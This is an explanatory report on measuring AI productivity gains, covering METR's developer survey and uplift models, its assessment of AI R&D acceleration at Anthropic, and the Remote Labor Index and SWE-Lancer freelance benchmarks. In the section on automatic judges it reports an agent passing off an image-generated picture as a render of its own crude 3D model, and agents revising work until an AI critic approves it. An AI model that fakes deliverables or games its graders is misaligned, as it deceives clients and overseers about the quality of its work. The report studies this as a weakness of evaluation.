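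Work that nobody would have attempted without AI also counts fully in activity records. A developer might spend an hour getting an agent to build a chart that nobody thought was worth the ten hours it would take by hand. If the developer judged correctly, the chart is worth at least one hour of work but less than ten. Researchers would have to ask the people who wanted the chart where its value falls in that range.

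## What developers and researchers report about their own speed

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about AI's effect on their speed and the value it added. In results published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median for value was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR worded the question.

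### Who answered and what they said

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years and used coding agents for seven months. METR found them through GitHub, university directories, X and its own staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and people with unusual views on AI may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. The medians may therefore not represent technical workers in general.

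METR defined value as whatever the respondent, their team or their managers would find valuable, and asked about it in three ways. First, it asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Second, it asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Third, it asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "about half" to the third, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably, so people evidently find this value hard to quantify.

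METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put the uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027.

METR looked closely at seven people who had reported an uplift in value of 10 or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this had raised the quantity of output more than its value. These seven people gave the most extreme answers, so their cases are weak evidence about the median.

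### Why speed and value differ

People change what they work on when AI makes some tasks cheaper. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes the uplift on *old tasks*, those a person would do without AI, from the uplift on *new tasks*, those they choose once they have it. Under some simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the two:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

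Take an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. A document always takes an hour. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer needs both kinds of work, so suppose the value of a day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
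| Time for the old tasks (4 documents, 0.8 pull requests) | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| Value of the day's work | 1.79 | 4 | 2.24 |
| Time for the new tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3 |

This engineer could truthfully report a threefold gain in speed but only slightly more than a twofold gain in value, much like the median respondent. The speed figure is higher because it includes the full 20 hours that the four pull requests would once have taken, at five hours each, although the engineer would never have spent that long on them.

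The gap can be much wider for tasks that people do only because they take little effort with AI, which *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls "Cadillac tasks". One coauthor, who had done almost no programming of this kind before, started using Claude Code to build personal apps that would once have taken months.

In another example from METR, an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI has no effect on the rest of the week, the speed uplift is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. METR had expected many cases like this and was surprised that the gap between speed and value in the survey was not larger.

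The inequality assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. If they shift toward tasks that AI only seems to speed up, the inequality can reverse.

### Estimating uplift from code output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR note of July 2026, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the researcher uplift implied by the eightfold rise. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having researchers do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, twice as fast.

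Kwa's model divides a researcher's time between coding and everything else:

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *U* is the researcher uplift, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more experiment design and analysis. The model assumes that AI helps only with coding and that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

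Suppose researchers spent half their time coding and AI makes coding four times as fast. If code is a poor substitute for other work, with σ = 0.5, then

$$U = \left[0.5 \times 4^{-0.5} + 0.5\right]^{-2} = 0.75^{-2} \approx 1.78$$

If it is a good substitute, with σ = 2, then

$$U = \left[0.5 \times 4 + 0.5\right]^{1} = 2.5$$

The same model gives the researchers' new division of time and the amount of code they write.

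| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift | 1.78 | 2.5 |
| Share of time spent coding with AI | 33% | 80% |
| Code output compared with before | 2.7 times | 6.4 times |

Researchers finish their coding quickly and spend the saved time on other work if σ = 0.5. If σ = 2, they code for most of the day because coding has become their most productive activity.

Outsiders don't know Anthropic's coding speedup, *g*, but they do know the rise in its code output, which Kwa calls *M*. The two are related by $M = g^{\sigma}/U^{\sigma-1}$, where *U* is the uplift. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, a σ of 0.5 implies that coding is about 23 times as fast and the uplift is 2.75, while a σ of 2 implies that coding is only 4.8 times as fast and the uplift is 2.91. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches $U = M^{\beta}$, which gives √8 ≈ 2.83. Once the code output is known, uncertainty about σ therefore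 has little effect on the estimated uplift.

The answer is much more sensitive to β. At σ = 1, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and recommends that a fuller analysis vary it.

The eightfold rise in lines of code may also greatly overstate the rise in useful code. From METR's first trial, Kwa roughly estimates that AI led developers to write 1.83 times as many lines for their tasks (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4. With that adjustment, the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because output per person went from 2.5 to 8 times the old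 level in half a year, and AI was already writing most of the code when that period began.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush estimates that the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. The simple formula then gives an uplift of only about 1.6.

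The speed of Anthropic's research as a whole also depends on computing power for experiments, so none of these figures measures it. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labor to the power 0.55. By that rule, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

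Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on evidence from elsewhere.

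METR was later able to compare what Anthropic staff said with the company's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they had employee surveys. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

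METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

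The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons: the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Either way, a benchmark index growing twice as fast does not establish that models are improving twice as fast at messier work.

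METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

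Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of Anthropic's report, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

### Does the error of early 2025 still apply?

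The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

The survey's figure of 1.3 for March 2025 is close to what those developers believed at the time, so it probably contains some of the same error. Any correction to the 2026 answers depends on what one assumes stayed the same. If speed is still overstated by a factor of 1.5, the reported threefold speed becomes a true speed of 2. But the developers' error was also 39 percentage points of completion time, and subtracting that from the 67% time saving implied by a threefold speed leaves 28%, or a speed of only 1.4.

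Little evidence supports choosing one of these corrections over the other, or assuming that either applies. In May 2026 METR knew of only one study, its own first trial, that had compared people's estimates with measured results for the same people and quantity. METR's later fixed-task pilot had no group working without AI, so it could not check such estimates.

The tools have changed enough that today's users could be right when they report a large gain. A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they could accept having been slowed down at the time but found a slowdown much harder to believe with later models. That is another self-report, but METR's second trial also pointed toward a time saving. However, the benefit may have become harder to estimate, because a developer in early 2025 only had to imagine doing the same two-hour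 task by hand, while a developer with agents may have to imagine doing several projects that they would never otherwise have started.

METR's own employees reported the lowest gains in value of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier error and may have corrected for it, the explanation METR weakly favors. Alternatively, they may have corrected too much, or their work may be less suited to AI.

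Anthropic's staff give much higher figures, with a median estimate of 4x for their own uplift in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x is also lower, but it excludes help with work other than coding.

By November, the labor uplift that Anthropic staff informally reported had reached a factor of about 12. Cotra argues that this fits METR's finding surprisingly well. Researchers need computing power as well as labor to find improvements, so labor must speed up by more than overall progress does. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would initially take a labor uplift of 4 to 9 times, and that sustaining that pace as the easier improvements run out might take about 10 times.

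The agreement weakly supports the self-reports, because the answer depends so much on the model. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of only 3.5 would double the speed of research, though the rule leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cotra also calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain.

Better surveys could reduce the uncertainty. METR recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of an employee's work more accurately than the employee does. It also wants to survey the same people again and compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report then. This comparison would test whether their answers are consistent, but not whether they are accurate.

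Survey respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of salary to keep their AI tools for a month. A stricter test, which METR suggests, would give each respondent some chance of actually losing access for the month, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. The heaviest users might refuse to take part, as they did in METR's second trial.

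## The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects given to agents alone

The Remote Labor Index tests how well AI agents complete freelance projects without human help. An agent gets the brief and files from a job that a freelancer has already done and hands in its own result. People then judge whether a client would accept it. Surveys and assisted trials instead measure what people achieve with AI, so their results depend partly on how well those people use it and fix its mistakes.

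The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, launched the index in October 2025. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects to a client's standard. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%.

### The projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 240 finished projects worth about $144,000. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The researchers hired 358 people with verified accounts and relevant experience, who had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site, and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. These freelancers supplied 550 projects, but the team discarded many because they were incomplete, unsuitable or hard to display. The team also used some digital work it found online, with the makers' permission, and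 commissioned a few pieces.

Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. One project was to build a dashboard that lets visitors explore why some countries score higher than others in the World Happiness Report. The input was a spreadsheet of scores, and the professional delivered a web page with a map linked to a more detailed chart.

The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 and a maximum of 450. Prices averaged $633, with a median of $200 and a maximum of $22,500. The professionals supplied all these figures, and some of the prices are estimates of what the work would fairly cost to redo. The total of $144,000 leaves out the 5% of projects with no known price. Completion times are unknown for 16% of projects.

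On average, the projects were about as long as the 275 Upwork jobs the researchers sampled for comparison, and more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier benchmarks. They also cover more kinds of work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance software jobs, while the index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 fields, including video, 3D modeling, architecture, graphic design, audio and game development.

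Mazeika and colleagues left out a lot of freelance work because they could not test it fairly or cheaply:

- physical work, such as local photography
- work with clients or in teams, such as tutoring and project management
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking
- work that evaluators could not view in a web browser, such as desktop applications
- most legal work, because the files contain personal information
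- content writing and related fields, partly because AI could already do many of the projects.

Leaving out client contact and teamwork probably makes the index easier for agents, but leaving out writing makes it harder. The index also has less software work than the real market. The researchers compared its mix of work with Upwork's by counting Upwork's categories rather than its jobs, and they note that the jobs lean more toward software. The 2.5% result at launch was therefore not an estimate of the share of freelance work that AI could do. It could have been too low for the market as a whole, since agents did best at writing and software.

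The agents also work under different rules from freelancers, who can ask what the client has in mind, show a draft and make changes. The agents are told not to ask questions, and they deliver only once. To compensate, the researchers kept only projects whose brief and files contained everything necessary, which real clients often fail to provide. These differences make the test less realistic, but it is unclear whether they raise or lower the score.

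Human professionals score 100% because the team kept only projects that a professional had completed successfully. A second freelancer with the same brief and no chance to ask questions would probably fail some of them, so an agent could match an ordinary freelancer while scoring well below 100%.

### How people judge the work

Evaluators use a web-based viewer that can open dozens of file types, including 3D models and architectural drawings. They read the brief and review the input files and the professional's delivery. They then examine the agent's delivery and decide whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They can rate it as falling short, as good, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's delivery is rated at least as good as the professional's.

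The team had tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish, so it chose a single overall judgment instead. Evaluators must hold the agent to the standard of the professional's actual delivery, so the agent may leave out something minor if the professional did too. Evaluators have up to 20 minutes and took an average of 11.4 at launch, partly because many of the agents' deliveries had obvious faults.

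The majority of three evaluators decides each case. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. When almost everything fails, people agree often even if they can't recognize good work. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliveries would agree in about 94% of cases:

$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.942$$

The researchers' own audits are better evidence. They rechecked every delivery that evaluators had accepted, which was feasible because there were so few. Two of the researchers also judged deliveries from 50 random projects to look for acceptable work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. If the true error rate is *x*, the chance of finding no errors in 50 projects is $(1-x)^{50}$, which falls to 5% when *x* is 5.8%. The audit therefore rules out an error rate much above 5.8%.

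That upper limit is more than twice the best score at launch. If evaluators had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the best agent's work, its true automation rate would have been about 8%. Nothing suggests that they did, and even at 8% the agent would have failed on most projects. But with this much possible error, small differences between early scores mean little.

### The relative score

An automation rate near zero is a poor way to compare agents, because nearly all of their work is judged unacceptable. The index therefore also gives agents a relative score, based on the Elo system used in chess. Evaluators see two agents' deliveries for the same project, with the professional's for reference, and decide which is closer to something a client would accept. They also compare overall quality, but this counts only if both deliveries are acceptable.

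The scale gives the professionals 1,000 points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For agents with scores $R_A$ and $R_B$,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

At launch, the commercial agent Manus had an Elo score of 509 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411. By this formula, evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time, although both agents failed almost every project. Elo scores can also rank agents differently from automation rates. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had a higher Elo score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer projects (1.3% versus 2.1%).

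Evaluators agreed less about these comparisons, giving the same answer 56.9% of the time. Random guessing among the three options would produce 33% agreement. Most disagreements involved one person calling a tie, and only 5.9% were direct contradictions.

An Elo score is a poor substitute for the automation rate. Taken literally, Manus's score of 509 would give it a 5.6% chance against the professional, over twice the rate evaluators found, because Elo fits all the comparisons to a single scale. Steady gains in Elo did show that agents were improving, even while hardly any of their work was good enough to sell.

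The accepted projects were also cheaper than average. Manus completed work worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, with 2.5% of the projects.

### Why the early agents failed

The researchers sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations. A delivery could have more than one kind of fault.

| Fault | Share of deliveries |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
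| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew childlike pictures out of basic shapes, or produced several views of a house in which the house looked different each time.

One of the failed projects was an advertisement for a tree-care company. The client supplied a recorded voiceover and wanted a flat 2D animation of about 60 seconds, with bold lettering, simple characters and smooth transitions. Evaluators rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro's version. For this job, an agent has to design the pictures, animate them convincingly and match them to the sound, and it can't tell whether it has succeeded without watching the result.

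Manus succeeded with a smaller advertising job. The client wanted two playful Halloween advertisements for Facebook that included its recipe pictures, the offer text and a coupon code. An image generator could do most of the work, and the agent could check the result from a still image.

Other successes included creating sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the music, writing reports and making interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially when this meant watching a video, moving around a 3D model or playing a game. Those failures reflect the agents' own limits, but missing or corrupted files may also come from the scaffold. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects using a command line, but only 0.8% using a graphical desktop. The difference is about two projects, so it is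 only weak evidence that the scaffold mattered.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score on *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard run by Scale AI's Scale Labs, rose slowly at first, from 2.5% to 4.17%. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the higher score in Anthropic's Cowork scaffold. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models, all of which beat that record. The latest scores are in the comparison table on *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the model it released on 9 November.

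| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Before July 2026 | Opus 4.6 with Cowork | 4.2% | 10 | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| July 2026, revised | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 13.6% to 23.3% |
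| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16.2% to 26.4% |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 16.5% to 26.9% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35.2% to 47.6% |

The project counts are the whole numbers out of 240 that match the published rates. The leaderboard gives no intervals. The intervals in the table assume that the projects are a random sample from a larger pool of similar work, and they don't account for judging errors.

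The rise from 10 projects to 99 is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the three agents between 17.9% and 21.3% could easily change with another set of projects. A newer model isn't always better. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%.

Leaked answers can't explain much of the rise unless the private projects have leaked. The organizers published ten projects as examples and kept 230 private for scoring. The published rates fit a total of 240 projects better than 230, so the scores may include the ten public ones. Even if a model had memorized all ten, they would add at most 4.2 percentage points to its rate.

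The 41.3% is also not a share of jobs, as *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) points out. Hinchcliffe adds that the score has doubled about every three months but may not keep doing so. That pace can't last long, because one more doubling would take the score to 83% and the next would exceed 100%.

### The missing projects in Fable 5's score

The Center for AI Safety originally gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and many others reported. The Decoder explains that Fable 5 had attempted only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. Hua used the same interruption as a natural experiment.

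A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. The other 22 projects could have gone either way, but they could not have moved the full score outside these limits:

$$\frac{35}{240} = 14.6\% \;\le\; \text{full score} \;\le\; \frac{35 + 22}{240} = 23.8\%$$

Even at the lower limit, Fable 5 would have been well ahead of Opus 4.8. These limits could be calculated, unlike in METR's second trial, because the number of missing projects was known and each could only succeed or fail.

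The 16.1% is a good estimate if the missing projects were no harder than the rest. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, cites the Center as saying that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The revised score of 15.8% fits 38 successes in 240 projects. If the first 35 successes still counted, Fable 5 completed three of the remaining 22 projects, or 14%, close to its rate on the others.

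### How much of the rise came from the models?

The agents of July 2026 had much better working conditions than those at launch.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Manus and ChatGPT agent as sold; otherwise OpenHands or Scale's own desktop scaffold | Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, with added control of a desktop |
| Software | Basic tools, with image, speech and video generators for some agents | More than 30 professional applications |
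| Time | One hour by default in Scale's scaffold | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Checking | Instructions to check the work, for some agents | A separate critic agent |

The Center for AI Safety found from the launch results that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it added a critic agent. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out.

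The Center says this improved results but doesn't say by how much. The number of accepted projects rose from 10 with Opus 4.6 to 20 with Opus 4.8, but the model, the scaffold and the budget all changed. Running Opus 4.6 in the new setup would separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold and budget, but the leaderboard has no such result.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both ran in Claude Code with the same desktop and the same kind of critic. Accepted projects rose from 20 with Opus 4.8 to 38 with Fable 5, and most of the increase probably came from the model. Fable 5 had three times the budget, mainly because its tokens cost more. The larger budget may have allowed some extra work, but the Center set both limits so that agents would not reach them on too many projects.

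Accepted projects rose from 10 to 38, a factor of 3.8. They doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but both the model and the setup changed, and how much each contributed is unknown. They then rose by a factor of 1.9 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Even if the new setup explained all of the first increase, better models would still account for about half of the total rise in proportional terms.

Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects, against 43 for Fable 5.1, but it is harder to tell how much of this latest jump came from the model rather than its scaffold or budget. The table on the Anthropic page doesn't give the scaffold or budget, leaving methods to a separate system card. It does show that Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort while the other models ran at their highest available setting, so a higher effort setting doesn't explain its lead. If the two Fable models had the same scaffold and budget,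 nearly all of the increase came from the model.

A spending limit in dollars would have helped the newer model a little. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices 20% below those of Fable 5.1, so the same money buys 25% more tokens. Anthropic also advertises the new model's skill at 3D design, animation and video with sound. Video and 3D modeling are among the index's largest fields, so improvement in those areas would raise this score more than a score based on office work.

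All-or-nothing grading can also turn a moderate improvement in an agent's accuracy into a large jump in its automation rate. Suppose a project has ten parts, the agent gets each right with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the client rejects the work if any part is wrong. The automation rate is then $q^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each part right | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| 69% | 2.5% |
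| 83% | 16% |
| 92% | 43% |

Under these assumptions, an agent that raised its reliability from 83% to 92% would nearly triple its score. The early agents may therefore have been more capable than a score of 2.5% suggests, and the jump from 17.9% to 41.3% may overstate how much the latest agents improved. On a benchmark of ordinary computer use in the same Anthropic table, Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%. The two benchmarks measure different things, but a small gain on this one is compatible with a large gain on the Remote Labor Index.

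Failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on each of the 240 projects, the total would have been $36,000 for 38 acceptable deliveries, or about $950 each, compared with the average of $633 that the freelancers charged. The actual cost was lower because many projects finished under the limit. But somebody also has to find the 38 good deliveries among the 240. Evaluators at launch took 11.4 minutes per delivery, and at that rate checking everything once would take about 46 hours. Those evaluators also had a professional's finished work for comparison.

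### Why automatic judges were too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI could do it. The AI judge, built from a leading model, opened both deliveries in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The Center calibrated the judge on four earlier agents (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max) by adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about the same share of their combined work as the human evaluators had, 3.3%. It then applied the judge to two newer models.

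| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

For GPT-5.5, the judge accepted about 43 projects and people accepted 15. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15, it wrongly accepted about 28, nearly two thirds of its total.

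The calibration could not prevent this. It made the judge accept the right number of projects from the earlier agents, but not necessarily the right projects. Most bad work from those agents also looked bad, so a judge could reject it at a glance. Newer models can produce work that looks professional but fails on closer inspection. If the judge relies on appearance, it will accept more of this work even though a client would still refuse it.

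In one architecture project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. The pictures were supposed to come from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen model without surface textures, and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not rendered from that model. A client who looked only at the picture might be pleased, and would have to open the 3D file and check the room's shape to discover the fake.

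The Center argues that AI judges share the weaknesses of the agents they grade, because checking the work properly requires using professional software, which current agents still do badly. The critic loop may have made this worse, because the newer agents revised their work until another AI approved it, so the remaining faults were more likely to be ones an AI would miss. The Center's test can't show how much this mattered.

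The automatic judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect), so it could help a developer tell whether a new version is better than the last. It is much less useful for measuring the gap between benchmarks and practice, which depends on the actual rate. In July 2026, it would have made the gap look considerably smaller than clients would have found it.

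Human evaluators may also need more time as the work improves. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often as deliveries became more complex, and suggested more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations. A 20-minute limit is more than enough to reject an empty file but may be too short to find a hidden fault in a convincing 3D model. Rechecking every accepted delivery also takes far more work with 99 acceptances than with six.

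### Longer projects were not harder

Because the index records how long each project took a professional, the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from it. The method assumes that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, but on the index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length.

METR's curve, with its 50% horizon of $e^{a/b}$, cannot produce a sensible answer from such data, because a slight change in slope moves the horizon from one absurd value to another. Suppose an agent completes 15.8% of one-hour projects, which makes *a* about −1.67 with time in hours. If *b* is 0.1, so that success falls very slowly with project length, the horizon is less than a thousandth of a second. If *b* is −0.1, so that success rises slowly, the curve reaches 50% at about 18 million hours.

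The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. The Center notes that agents still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly. Yet in minutes they could finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours. An agent may handle the many steps of a long programming job well but lack the one ability that a short transcription requires.

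This does not refute METR's time horizons, which mostly concern software and similar technical work. The Center accepts that in specific fields such as coding, how long a task takes a human is a good guide to its difficulty. But a time horizon of a working week in software gives little reason to expect an agent to complete even an hour's work in architecture or animation.

The evidence for the flat pattern is still limited. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had only 15 and 20 successes, so few fall into each length group. The times are the professionals' own figures, often rounded and missing for some projects. Longer projects may also happen to include more of the work that suits AI, which could hide an effect of length within each field. The researchers also excluded content writing, which probably includes many short jobs that agents do well. Including those jobs would raise the success rate on short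 projects and might restore some of the downward slope.

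## Paid software tasks and other evidence from freelance markets

The Remote Labor Index mainly counts the projects an agent completes, so a $50 job counts as much as a $5,000 one. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, released in February 2025, also adds up what clients paid for the work. It contains more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork worth $1 million in total, or about $700 on average.

SWE-Lancer has coding tasks and management tasks. In a coding task, the agent fixes a bug or adds a feature, and end-to-end tests check the result by operating the program as a user would. In a management task, the agent reads several proposals for a job and succeeds if it picks the one the original manager chose.

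Guessing is much more likely to succeed on the management tasks than on the coding tasks. A model picking at random from four proposals would be right a quarter of the time, while random code would almost never pass a test. A single total for both kinds of task can therefore make a model look better at coding than it is.

At launch, leading models could not solve most of the tasks, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), which built a similar benchmark. That result describes the models of early 2025 and does not show what current agents can do.

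### Tasks completed and money earned

A benchmark that scores by payment gives the agent the full price of each job it completes and nothing for the rest. The share of money earned is

$$\text{share of money} = \text{share of tasks} \times \frac{\text{average price of completed tasks}}{\text{average price of all tasks}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has ten jobs worth $4,000 in total: eight at $100, one at $1,200 and one at $2,000.

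| Agent | Jobs completed | Share of tasks | Money earned | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The eight $100 jobs | 80% | $800 | 20% |
| B | The two expensive jobs | 20% | $3,200 | 80% |

Agent A looks four times as good as agent B by one measure and a quarter as good by the other. Manus showed the same pattern as agent A on the Remote Labor Index, but to a lesser degree.

Weighting tasks by price is reasonable if expensive jobs are harder or matter more to clients. But price also depends on how urgent the job was, what the client could afford and where the freelancer lived. Chance also affects price-weighted scores more than it affects the share of tasks completed. In the example, success or failure on the $2,000 job alone changes the share of money earned by 50 percentage points and the share of tasks completed by 10.

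The method also needs reliable prices. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* uses estimated prices for more than 1,100 freelance-style programming tasks. It gives an average of about $306 and a total of roughly $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at $306 come to about $337,000. Either at least one of these figures is wrong, or they describe different sets of tasks.

### Why the score is not an income

Completing $300,000 worth of SWE-Lancer jobs does not show that an agent could earn $300,000 as a freelancer. A freelancer has to find each job, win it against other bidders and agree with the client on what it includes, all before the point where the benchmark starts. The client also has to accept the work, which passing tests does not guarantee.

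Failure has worse consequences in a freelance market than in a benchmark. An agent that fails four benchmark jobs out of five is still credited with the full price of the fifth. A freelancer with that record would have to give refunds and would soon have reviews bad enough to deter new clients. Someone must also pay for the agent's computing time, including on failed jobs.

Clients paid these prices when a person had to do the job, and the prices would fall if agents could do it. If an agent could do a $500 job for $5 of computing, anyone with access to the same model could offer to do it for less than $500, and competition would push the price down.

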